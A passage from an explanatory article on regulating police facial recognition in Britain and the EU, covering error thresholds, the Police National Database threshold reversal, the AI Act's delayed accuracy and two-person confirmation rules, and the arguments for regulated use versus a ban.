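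The announcement sets no maximum error rate. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics. He supports the plans, but in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and whether the regulator will have enough money. As of 17 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

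Mandatory testing alone would not have prevented what happened with the Police National Database. The laboratory had tested the algorithm and found the errors, and the police chiefs knew the result when they reversed their decision. A rule to prevent that failure would have to cover the threshold as well as the algorithm, and require forces to publish the threshold and the reasons for any change to it.

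Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include most police face recognition, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and suppliers must state that level in the instructions. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people at a distance until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this check disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities from it.

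These rules are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review, a July 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same new date.

The Act doesn't set a numerical accuracy requirement either, which still leaves much of the decision about acceptable error to whoever chooses the threshold. The two-person rule will help only to the extent that the second check is independent of the first.

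### Use under safeguards, or prohibition

Supporters of regulated use point to arrests. The Home Office credits the fixed cameras in Croydon with helping to catch people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also reports that police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, compares the technology with fingerprints and DNA and trusts officers to make the final decision.

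Supporters can also argue that errors are a reason to replace a bad algorithm rather than ban all algorithms. The Idemia test supports this, since the new product avoided errors that the old one made on the same faces. A ban would also give up correct matches that other methods might not provide.

The evidence that cameras reduce crime is weaker. The Metropolitan Police reported 10.5% less crime in the Croydon area than a year earlier, but without a comparison area, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the cameras. Big Brother Watch notes that the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime in Essex during or after deployments.

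The group calls live face recognition a tool of mass surveillance with no place in a democracy, and adds that if police use it anyway, it must at least not discriminate. Better algorithms can resolve the concern about discrimination but may strengthen the objection to mass surveillance, because a camera that recognises everyone reliably is also better at tracking them.

Opponents can also cite the Police National Database to argue that safeguards are unreliable when the people who control a setting benefit from loosening it. The police dropped their safeguard within about a month, and the public found out more than a year later. This is strong evidence against leaving the choice to the police alone, but weaker evidence for a ban, because Britain has not yet tried a regulator with the power to stop them.
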